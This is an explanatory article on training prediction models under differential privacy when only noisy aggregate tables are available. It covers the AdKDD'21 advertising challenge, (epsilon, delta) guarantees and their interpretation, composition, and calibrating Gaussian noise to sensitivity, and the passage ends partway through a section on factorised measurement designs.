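# Training models under differential privacy when only noisy aggregates are available

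## What does it mean to train a model when only noisy totals are available?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's data can change the results a computation releases. Data holders usually meet it by adding random noise to those results. The standard way to train a prediction model under differential privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which adds noise at every training step. DP-SGD has to compute on individual people's data, which some analysts cannot do. They have to build a model from totals over many people that already contain noise. This condition is called aggregate-only access.

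Online advertising is the best-documented case. Advertisers train models to predict whether a person will click on an ad, and they bid for ad space based on the prediction. *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia et al., 2022) describes a proposal, backed by Google, for a browser interface called the Measurement API, which would give advertisers noisy totals instead of a log of individual ad displays. The model would be trained on these totals, but it would run inside the browser, where it could use the details of each display to make its predictions.

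Device makers face similar limits when they study how people use their products. Apple polls devices whose owners have opted in about whether a given fragment has appeared in a prompt for its custom emoji feature. Each device sends back either the true answer or a random one, and Apple sets the share of random answers so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can detect it.

Official statistics are a third case, though a shrinking one in the United States. The Census Bureau added differentially private noise to published data in recent years, including after the 2020 Census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). In June 2026 the bureau's parent, the Department of Commerce, ordered that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies", and put coarsening (publishing broader categories) first among the permitted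 methods.

### Records, labels and a step of training

A record is one row of data, made up of features, which are known in advance, and usually a label, which is what the model predicts. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (Gilotte, Ben Yahmed and Rohde, 2022) gives a toy dataset of five records with three features each. Suppose each record is one display of an ad, and the label is 1 if the person clicked.

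| Record | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | a | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A | b | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B | b | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | B | a | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | A | b | 0 |

A prediction model is a formula that turns the features of a record into a probability for its label. Logistic regression, a simple and common one, first computes a score

s = w0 + w1·[feature 1 is 2] + w2·[feature 2 is B] + w3·[feature 3 is a],

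where each bracket equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not. It then converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The four numbers w0 to w3 are the model's parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The usual loss for clicks is the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a record with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a record with label 0, where p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. If all four parameters start at zero, the model predicts 0.5 for everyone and the loss on every record is 0.693.

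The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. In logistic regression, each entry is the prediction error, p minus the label, multiplied by that parameter's bracket (or by 1 for w0). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a record or a small batch at random, computes the gradient at the current parameters, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats.

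For record 1, the prediction is 0.5 and the label is 1, so the error is −0.5. The record has B and a but not 2, so the gradient is (−0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5). With a step size of 1, the parameters become (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The record's score is now 1.5, its predicted probability is 0.82, and its loss has fallen to 0.20.

The same step makes the prediction for record 3 worse. Record 3 shares the value B with record 1, so its predicted probability has risen to 0.73, although this person did not click, and its loss has risen to 1.31. If SGD picks record 3 next, the gradient is (0.73, 0, 0.73, 0) and the parameters move to (−0.23, 0, −0.23, 0.5). This second gradient depends on record 3's features and label and on the parameters produced by the first step, so nobody could have computed it before training began. Real training runs take many thousands of such steps, and each one uses the records again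 with a slightly different model.

### The same data as tables

A contingency table gives the number of records, and here also the sum of the labels, for each value or combination of values of chosen features. The toy dataset has three pairs of features and so yields three pairwise tables, stacked here into one. (Three rows of the version that Gilotte and colleagues print do not match their own records; the figures below follow the records.)

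| Features | Values | Records | Label sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, A | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, B | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, A | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, B | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, a | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, b | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, a | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | A, a | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | A, b | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | B, a | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | B, b | 1 | 0 |

The aggregated tables keep much of the information in the original data. Adding up rows gives the overall click rate (three in five) and the rate for any single value. For example, both displays with the value 2 led to a click, compared with one in three for the value 1. The tables also show how two features act together. Displays with B always led to a click when they also had a, but never when they had b.

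Pairwise tables can lose patterns that involve three or more features at once. Suppose a dataset has eight records, one for each combination of three binary features, and the label is 1 when an even number of the features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The label can be predicted perfectly from the full records. Yet every row of every pairwise table contains two records and a label sum of one, as we would expect if the labels were coin tosses. Gilotte and colleagues use a similar pattern to show where a model fitted to pairwise tables must go wrong. Adding a table for all three features would fix the problem, but a table over all the features in a dataset is equivalent to the full dataset.

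Exact tables can also reveal too much about individuals. The toy tables are enough to reconstruct the whole dataset. No record combines A with a, so both records with a must have B. One of them has 1, the other has 2, and both have label 1. The row for 1 and B covers two records, so the other record in that row must have b, and the row for B and b shows that its label is 0. The two records with A both have b; one has 1 and label 0, and the other has 2 and label 1. Larger datasets are harder to reconstruct in full, but a row with a count of one still describes a single person.

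The remedy is to add noise to the totals. In an illustration by Diemert and colleagues, a row with 3,000 displays and 23 clicks comes out as 3,411.1 displays and −2.5 clicks. A negative number of clicks is impossible in reality, but the analyst has to work with such entries. How much the noise matters depends on the size of the count. For their competition, Diemert and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 17 to every entry. That is much larger than any entry in the toy tables, where none exceeds 2, but less than 0.1% of the count in a row with 22,500 displays.

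Ecological inference is an older statistical term for predicting individual outcomes from totals. In easier versions, the analyst has each individual's features and lacks only the individual labels. The advertising proposal treats both features and labels as sensitive, so the analyst gets both only as totals. Diemert and colleagues call this the most challenging setting.

### Who computes, and who sees what

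Three parties take part. People contribute data, a data holder or aggregation service adds up the contributions, adds noise and releases only the result, and an analyst wants to train a model from it. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes the usual arrangement, in which people hand their data to an aggregator that they trust to add the noise correctly, and a stricter one, the local model, in which they don't have to trust the collector. Apple's polling uses the local model, since each device randomises its own answer. One organisation can also fill two roles. For example, a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' data is both data holder and analyst.

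An analyst can have one of three levels of access to the data. An analyst with access to the records has something like the five-row table above, and can try any model on it and look at any row again at any time.

A more restricted analyst never receives the records but can request gradients computed on them. Federated learning works this way. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), on Google's phone keyboard, describes rounds in which hundreds to thousands of devices download the current model, run SGD on their own data and upload the resulting model changes, which a server immediately averages. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists as an advantage that raw data never leaves the device, but adds that the basic design offers no formal privacy guarantee. Gradients can reveal the data, as in the toy example, where the gradient of record 1 was (−0.5,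 0, −0.5, −0.5). The zero reveals that feature 1 is not 2, the other entries reveal B and a, and the minus sign reveals a click. Larger models also leak data through their gradients, and *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) cites attacks that used gradients to reconstruct training data down to the pixel.

Under aggregate-only access, the analyst gets only noisy tables of counts, which are the same whatever model the analyst wants to train. Gradients on request depend on the model, though they can also be totals. In the federated systems that *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes, analysts can't see individual users' messages either, but somebody repeatedly runs the analyst's current model on the records and reports the results.

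### Protecting people and restricting the analyst

Whether the released output protects the people in the data is a question of output privacy, while what the analyst may see during the computation is a question of input privacy. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that output privacy limits how much anyone can learn about individuals from a model after its training. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes input privacy as keeping the parties who take part in a computation from learning one another's data, and output privacy as keeping the recipient of the result from working backwards to the inputs.

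Training can limit what a model reveals about the records without limiting who sees them, or the reverse. A hospital that runs DP-SGD on its own records can publish a model that protects its patients, although its analysts saw every record. In federated learning without noise, the server never collects the records, but the finished model may still contain them in some form. NIST cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted social security numbers from trained language models. Similarly, the exact tables in the toy example would keep an analyst from seeing the five records directly, but the analyst could reconstruct all of them.

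Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about any one person's data. Aggregate-only access restricts what the analyst may see, and a data holder can impose it for legal or commercial reasons as well as for privacy. So an analyst may not be able to run DP-SGD through a differentially private interface, even though DP-SGD is itself differentially private.

### The problem as stated in 2022

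In their review of earlier work, Diemert and colleagues list the known ways to train a model privately: adding noise to the finished parameters, to the function that training minimises, or during training, as DP-SGD does. They write that all of these rely on individual records (which may themselves be noisy) or on "complex functions like gradients" computed in the browser, and that the Measurement API proposal allowed for neither. A later survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), also lists a method that trains separate models on small subsets of the data and combines their results with noise, but this method needs individual records too.

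Diemert and colleagues claim that private training methods need records or gradients, and that the browser would not supply them. They offer no proof that the algorithms need these inputs, and the browser's limits apply to one design, which could be changed. Their review also mentions MaskedLARK, a competing proposal from Microsoft in which browsers would carry out masked gradient operations. Gilotte and colleagues describe the obstacle more mildly. They write that private training methods "may be practically difficult to apply" when an outside party wants the model, because that party would need some way to query noisy gradients of its own model, and the two organisations would have to divide the training system between them.

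Noisy tables can still be useful for training. The winning entry in the competition's click task had a log loss within 2.5 percent of that of a model trained on all the records, but it also used unlabeled individual records, which a real system might not provide.

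## What does an (epsilon, delta) guarantee promise?

Noise hides one person's part in a total only to some degree, and the numbers epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) measure that degree. They describe the random procedure that produces a release, called a mechanism, and not the particular table that comes out of it. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

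Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry et al., 2006) defined the case δ = 0, now called pure differential privacy. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi et al., 2006) added δ, which let the definition cover Gaussian noise.

### The terms of the formula

Neighbouring datasets differ in one privacy unit, which for now is one record. Some papers form a neighbour by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one. In the toy dataset of five ad displays, deleting record 1 gives a neighbour under add-or-remove, and changing its label from 1 to 0 gives one under replacement. The 2006 paper used replacement, while its journal version (2017) uses add-or-remove. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with ε = 1 under add-or-remove may have an ε of up to 2 under replacement.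 Two published values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones nobody will ever collect, and it must still hold when D and D′ are swapped. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random draws. The guarantee therefore makes no assumption about how the data arose or what an observer already knows.

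The guarantee also has to hold for every set of outputs. Checking each output separately is enough only when δ is 0. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows this with a mechanism that prints the entire dataset next to a random number between 1 and 1/δ. Each output has a probability of at most δ, so it passes the separate check, even though the mechanism protects nobody's privacy.

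Randomised response, an old survey technique, is the simplest mechanism that meets the definition. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is then exactly e^ε times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. At ε = 1, people tell the truth 73% of the time.

### From epsilon to odds

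Suppose an observer knows four of the five toy records and wants to know whether the fifth is in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds that it is, after seeing the output, equal the prior odds times the ratio of the output's probability with the fifth record to its probability without it. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
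|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

When δ is positive, an observer who starts from even odds can guess correctly with probability at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) cites this bound.

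The same limit has a form that needs no prior belief. Let S be the set of outputs on which the observer answers "the record is in the data". The probability of S when the record is present is the true positive rate of this test, and its probability when the record is absent is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer with a 5% false positive rate has at most a 13.6% chance of detecting a record that is present. Swapping D and D′ shows that the true positive rate is also at most 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false positive rate), a limit that matters when ε is large.

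### Why delta must be far below 1/n

A mechanism that publishes one of n records at random satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet every run exposes someone's record. Replacing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, because the mechanism picks that record with probability 1/n. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues used this example in 2006 to explain why they bounded the ratio of probabilities and not their difference. Standard summaries of attack performance can also miss the problem. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (De Fondeville, 2026) analyses a mechanism that usually returns a constant and sometimes a random record, and finds that its curve of true against false positives can stay close to that of blind guessing.

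A δ somewhat below 1/n, where n is the number of records, still gives a weak guarantee. A mechanism that publishes each record independently with probability δ is (0, δ)-differentially private when neighboring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. With 50,000 records and δ = 10^(−5), values that researchers have used for image classifiers, this mechanism would expose at least one record in about 39% of runs. Vadhan requires δ to shrink faster than any power of 1/n and interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure.

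No output of a Gaussian mechanism proves that a record was present. Some rare outputs are more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other, and δ accounts for them. An (ε, δ) pair alone doesn't show whether a mechanism's outputs can prove that a record was present.

### Reusing a release, and releasing again

Any computation on the output of a differentially private mechanism keeps the same ε and δ, a property called post-processing. An analyst who holds noisy tables can set negative counts to zero, fit a hundred models and publish all of them without increasing ε or δ. An attacker can't weaken the guarantee with a faster computer or with data that appears years later. Post-processing covers only what is computed from the release, so a model that also uses individual records, as the winning entry in the 2021 advertising competition did, needs a separate privacy argument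 for those records.

Each new release from the same records adds to the privacy loss. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, and so do the deltas. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved this for queries that an analyst chooses after seeing earlier answers. A data holder can therefore fix a privacy budget in advance and stop answering once the sum reaches it. If the holder in the toy example released each of the three pairwise tables at ε = 1, the total would be ε = 3, since every record counts in all three. The rows within one table do not add up, because adding a record changes only one of them. The rule also applies across organisations. In an example from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, two hospitals share some patients and each runs an ε-differentially private analysis, so a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

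Simple addition overstates the loss when releases are many. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under D and D′. It can reach ε on any one release, but it is sometimes negative, and its average is only of the order of ε². Over k releases the random part grows roughly with the square root of k. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. For k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, and any δ′ above zero, the total epsilon is at most

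ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1),

and the total delta is kδ + δ′. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 come to ε = 10 by addition, but to 1.76 by this formula with δ′ = 10^(−6). For fewer than about 28 such releases, plain addition gives the smaller number. DP-SGD takes thousands of steps and relies on tighter methods still, called privacy accountants.

### Groups and the privacy unit

Changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so changing k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). A pure guarantee of ε for one record is therefore a guarantee of kε for a group of k. For example, if ε = 0.5 for each record, a family of four with one record each has a joint guarantee of ε = 2.

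Delta grows much faster, because each step also multiplies the deltas from earlier steps by e^ε. After k steps it reaches δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Suppose an advertising log gives each ad display a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), and one person saw ten ads. That person's guarantee under group privacy is then ε = 10 with a δ of about 0.013, more than ten thousand times the δ for a single display.

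The choice of privacy unit can matter more than the choice of ε. De Fondeville lists individuals, households and single records as possible units, and Kulynych and colleagues stress that the guarantee is meaningful only if neighbouring datasets differ in all the data about one unit. Many systems protect one user over a set period. If the unit is one user on one day and ε is 1, basic composition allows up to ε = 30 for that user over 30 days. A data holder can avoid this growth by choosing the user as the unit, but then has to limit how much each user contributes or add more noise.

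### Central and local privacy

In the central model, which is the usual arrangement, a trusted aggregator adds the noise. In the local model, which Apple's polling uses, the inequality applies to each person's message, for any two values that person's data could take.

The local model is less accurate. For a yes-or-no question put to a million people with ε = 1, a trusted party can add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the number of yes answers, while an estimate of that number from randomised responses has a standard deviation of about 960. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues show that the gap grows with the square root of the number of people. One advantage of local collection is that the collector can estimate the count in any subgroup from the same responses with no further privacy loss.

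Cryptography can remove the need for a single trusted party without requiring local noise. *Our Data, Ourselves* describes a protocol in which the participants jointly generate the noise and add it to the sum. The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of them misbehave.

### What lies outside the guarantee

Differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's participation makes. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, which raises Mary's insurance premiums but also leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Her premiums would rise whether or not her data was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation.

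For the same reason, the limits on belief in the table above apply only to an observer who already knows the rest of the data. An observer who doesn't know that smoking and lung disease are linked can learn it from a differentially private study, and can then raise their estimate of a particular smoker's risk by far more than a factor of e^ε. A click model trained on noisy totals makes this kind of inference when it predicts the behaviour of people who contributed nothing to the totals. De Fondeville restricts privacy in this setting to the confidentiality of collected data, and notes that European and Swiss data protection law make a similar distinction.

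### Is one pair of numbers a good summary?

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains what a buyer should examine besides the parameters, and describes common pitfalls in implementing differential privacy in software.

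Researchers also disagree about the parameters. Deep learning papers often treat any ε below 10 as acceptable, according to Kulynych and colleagues, although ε = 10 allows near-certain guesses. Kulynych and colleagues also cite experiments in which mechanisms with an ε above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction attacks. The discrepancy arises partly because a mechanism satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger ε at each smaller δ, and a paper that reports one pair omits the rest of this curve.

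Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that other researchers had trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10^(−5). Based on the pair alone, an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% might detect over 99.9% of the training records. The full curve shows that this attacker can detect at most 61%.

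They propose reporting a single number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. A mechanism has this guarantee if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, any test's true positive rate is at most Φ(Φ^(−1)(false positive rate) + μ). The table compares the two ways of reporting the same Gaussian mechanism, with δ = 10^(−5) and a false positive rate of 1%.

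| ε | μ | Highest true positive rate, from the pair | Highest true positive rate, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.9% | 37.2% |

Values of μ can also be compared across papers, whereas values of ε can be compared only at the same δ. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10^(−5) is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−9), as Kulynych points out in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, a 2026 guest post on privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines's blog. The first mechanism has μ = 1.31 and the second has μ = 1.26.

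A single μ does not suit every mechanism. Gomez and colleagues measure the misfit by how far both error rates on the true curve would have to fall before that curve was no better than the reported one. For the image classifier, the misfit is about 0.1% with μ and more than 21% with the (epsilon, delta) pair. For randomised response, it is 5.8% with μ, and μ overstates the risk most when false positives are rare. Some mechanisms have no finite μ, including any that publishes a record outright with a small probability. In such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve or the tightest guarantee available. They compute μ as a strict upper bound, so they reject the objection that it is only an approximation for large numbers of steps.

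The 2025 paper by Kulynych and colleagues, which shares most of its authors with the μ proposal, uses the full curve to bound the success of practical attacks. The attacker knows every record but one and tries to single out that record, infer one of its attributes or reconstruct it. Each attack has a baseline, the success rate possible without the release. With the release, the success rate can't exceed the highest true positive rate the curve allows when the false positive rate equals the baseline. For the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^(−10), a standard conversion implies that an attribute inference attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. Under the new bound, it could gain at most 52. In a text classification task, setting the noise by the new bound raised accuracy from 52% to 70% at the same level of risk.

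How serious a risk looks still depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. At μ = 1.5, an attack with a baseline of 1 in 10,000 can succeed at most 1.3% of the time, a small gain in percentage points but a 132-fold increase. De Fondeville favours the ratio, called relative disclosure risk, because epidemiology has made such measures familiar to non-specialists. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, but with Gaussian noise the maximum ratio grows without limit as the baseline shrinks.

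## How much Gaussian noise does a set of released totals need?

For a given ε and δ, the amount of noise a data holder must add depends on the sensitivity of the release, which is the most that one privacy unit can change the released numbers.

### Two ways to measure sensitivity

L1 sensitivity adds up the absolute changes in all the released numbers. L2 sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squares, or the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. For a release f with entries f1, f2 and so on,

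Δ1 = max Σ |fi(D) − fi(D′)| and Δ2 = max √( Σ (fi(D) − fi(D′))² ),

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets D and D′. The holder can therefore work out the sensitivity from the design of the tables, without looking at the data.

The toy dataset has three pairwise tables, each with a record count and a label sum in every row. A new record with label 1 falls in one row of each table and raises both numbers in that row by 1. Six numbers change by 1, so the L1 sensitivity is 6 and the L2 sensitivity is √6, or about 2.4. The number of rows in each table doesn't affect either sensitivity. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacement, a record can leave one row and enter another in each table, which changes twelve numbers and raises the L2 sensitivity to √12, or about 3.5.

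### Why Gaussian noise suits many counts

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponentially falling tails. It gives pure differential privacy when the noise has scale Δ1/ε, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √2 · Δ1/ε. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to Δ2 and needs a positive δ.

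For a single count, Laplace noise is the better choice. At ε = 1 its standard deviation is 1.4, while Gaussian noise needs 3.7 at δ = 10^(−5). Gaussian noise is better when one person can affect many counts. *The magic of Gaussian noise*, a blog post by Damien Desfontaines, gives the example of a dataset of how many patients visited each of 50 kinds of specialist. One patient may have visited all 50, so the L1 sensitivity is 50 but the L2 sensitivity is √50, or about 7.1. The standard deviation of the noise on each count is then 71 for Laplace and 26 for Gaussian. The two are almost equal when one person can affect seven counts, and Gaussian noise is smaller from eight onwards.

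Part of this advantage comes from allowing a positive δ. With the same δ, advanced composition lets Laplace noise grow with the square root of the number of counts too, but when there are many counts, its standard deviation must still be about 1.4 times that of Gaussian noise. Laplace noise also produces more extreme values. On average, 849 in a million draws lie more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one for Gaussian noise.

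When a release contains many numbers, no other noise distribution does much better than the Gaussian. Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou prove in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) that, in the limit of many released values, no additive noise with the same mean squared error as Gaussian noise achieves a smaller δ. The result holds for any δ below a threshold, which is at least 0.65 at ε = 1, so it covers every δ used in practice. The proof does not show how many values are enough, and for short lists Wei and colleagues found distributions with up to 15% less error than the Gaussian.

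Gaussian noise can be improved on more when only a single number is released. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) draws the noise from several normal curves spaced one sensitivity apart, each lower by a factor of e^ε than its neighbour nearer the centre. This roughly halves the expected error compared with Gaussian noise, but the method works only for one number at a time.

### The classical formula and the exact condition

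The classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism is

σ = Δ2 · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

and its proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that it adds too much noise when ε is small and that it cannot hold for every larger ε.

Their analysis starts from the privacy loss (the log probability ratio), which under Gaussian noise has a normal distribution with mean Δ2²/(2σ²) and a variance of twice that. The classical proof chooses σ so that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is stricter than the definition requires, because the same outputs can also occur under D′, and the definition subtracts e^ε times that probability. Balle and Wang keep both terms. The Gaussian mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

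Φ(Δ2/(2σ) − εσ/Δ2) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ2/(2σ) − εσ/Δ2) ≤ δ,

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. No formula gives σ directly, but the left side falls as σ rises, so a computer can quickly search for the smallest σ that works. Only the ratio Δ2/σ matters, and this ratio is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy.

For a sensitivity of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), the classical formula gives a σ of 4.84, while the exact condition gives 3.73 and so reduces the variance by 41%. At large ε, the classical formula gives too little noise. Its σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, but Balle and Wang prove that, for any practical δ, σ must be at least Δ2/√(2ε). With less noise than that, the average privacy loss would exceed ε. At ε = 100 and δ = 10^(−10), the classical σ is below this minimum.

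### The noise in the 2021 competition

Diemert and colleagues explain in an appendix how they chose the noise for their advertising data. They released 171 tables, one for each pair of 19 features, and 19 more for the single features. Each row had three counts: displays, clicks and sales. One record falls in one row of each table and can raise each of that row's counts by 1, so it can change 190 × 3 = 570 numbers. The L2 sensitivity is therefore √570, about 23.9. For a target of ε = 10 and δ = 10^(−10), they used the method in Desfontaines's post to get a noise standard deviation of 17.

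This much noise satisfies the exact condition. At ε = 10 the first term is 6.9 × 10^(−11) and the second is 5.7 × 10^(−11), so δ is about 1.2 × 10^(−11), roughly an eighth of the target. A σ of 16.31 would have been enough. The classical formula, used here outside its proven range, gives a σ of 16.28, which is slightly too small because it puts δ at 1.09 × 10^(−10), just above the target.

At σ = 17 and δ = 10^(−10), ε is about 9.5. That is high, though Liu and colleagues list higher values in real use, including 14.4 for LinkedIn's labour market statistics and 19.61 for the 2020 Census redistricting data. At this noise level μ is 1.40, so an attacker with a 1% false positive rate has at most an 18% chance of detecting a record that is present.

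Diemert and colleagues also describe a way to lower the sensitivity by releasing counts that don't overlap. A display that led to a sale appears in all three of the original counts. A holder could instead release the number of sales, of clicks without a sale and of displays without a click. Each record then changes only one number per table, and the sensitivity falls to √190, about 13.8. They write that the same noise would then have given ε = 5, a figure they had announced by mistake during the competition. That figure is slightly too low, because the exact δ at ε = 5 is 4.9 × 10^(−10), about five times the target. Meeting the target would take a σ of about 17.7 at ε = 5, or an ε of 5.2 at the original σ.

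With this improvement, however, an analyst has to add two noisy numbers to get the number of clicks and three to get the number of displays. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each total under both ways of counting.

| Counting method | σ per released number | Displays | Clicks | Sales | ε at δ = 10^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three overlapping counts | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 9.5 |
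| One category per record | 17 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 17 | 5.2 |
| One category per record | 9.8 | 17 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

At the same level of privacy, counting each record once leaves the noise in the display totals unchanged and cuts it by 18% for clicks and 42% for sales. The larger cut for sales is useful because only about 0.5% of displays led to a sale.

### Rows deleted before the noise

The calculation above assumes that adding noise was the only change made to the true counts. But before adding it, Diemert and colleagues removed every row of the pairwise tables with a true count below 10, to keep the dataset small. They acknowledge that this is incompatible with differential privacy.

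Suppose exactly ten displays share a certain publisher and campaign, so the release includes a row for that combination. If one of the ten records were missing, the true count would be nine and the release would omit the row. An observer who knows the other nine records can therefore tell whether the tenth is in the data by checking whether the row exists. The row appears with probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under its neighbour, so differential privacy holds only with δ = 1, however much noise the holder adds to the published counts.

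The correct order is to add noise to every possible row, including the empty ones, and then delete rows with small noisy counts. The deletion is then post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But some features in the competition had up to 100,000 values, so a pair of them has about 10 billion possible rows. With σ = 17 and a cut-off of 10, about 28% of the empty rows, or nearly 3 billion, would remain by chance. A cut-off of 85 would leave only about 3,000 of them, but it would also remove most real rows with fewer than 85 displays.

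Hashing avoids this problem. A hash function assigns each combination of values to one of a fixed number of slots. The assignment looks random, but the same combination always goes to the same slot. The holder adds up the counts in each slot and adds noise to every total, including those of empty slots. The list of slots does not depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about which combinations occurred. However, unrelated combinations sometimes share a slot, and the analyst then sees only their sum.

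Diemert and colleagues tested this with 2^24 slots, about 17 million, and the same noise. They measured accuracy by normalised cross-entropy, the share of uncertainty about the label that a model removes, and it fell only from 0.292 to 0.291. The model also used unlabelled individual records, so the test shows how much accuracy is lost through hashing but doesn't show what tables alone can achieve.

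Their version also needs a correction because all 190 tables share the same slots. Two entries from one record can land in the same slot and change it by 2 instead of 1. If the hash function spreads entries evenly, this happens to about one record in 900. A single collision raises the sensitivity only from 23.9 to 24.0, but the guarantee has to cover the worst possible record, which may have several. A holder can prevent collisions by giving each table its own block of slots, which brings the sensitivity back to √570.

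### Users with several records

The competition's noise protects single records, and Diemert and colleagues say in a footnote that a user with several records would need more noise. If a user can contribute up to ten records, all ten may fall in the same rows, and each of the 570 numbers may change by 10. The sensitivity is then ten times as large, about 239, and the holder would need a σ of 170 to protect the user as well as a σ of 17 protects a single record. If σ stayed at 17, the user's ε would be about 187 at δ = 10^(−10).

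Ten records that fall in different rows would change the totals by only √10 times as much as one record. But the holder has to plan for the worst case unless the design of the tables rules it out. A common compromise is to keep only a few records per user. With a limit of three, σ would be 51, but the totals would underrepresent the most active users.

### Better designs than independent noise

Adding independent noise to each table does not account for the overlap between tables. Every table that includes a feature also contains the totals for that feature alone, so 19 features with one table per pair yield 18 separate noisy versions of each feature's totals. *Weighted Fourier Factorizations* (Lebeda, Nikolov and Tang, 2025) describes a way to measure each shared quantity only once.

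The method is easiest to follow when every feature has two values, as in the toy dataset. The holder measures three kinds of number:

- the total number of records;
- for each feature, the number of records with its first value minus the number with its second;
- for each pair of features, the number of records with both first values or both second values, minus the number with one of each.

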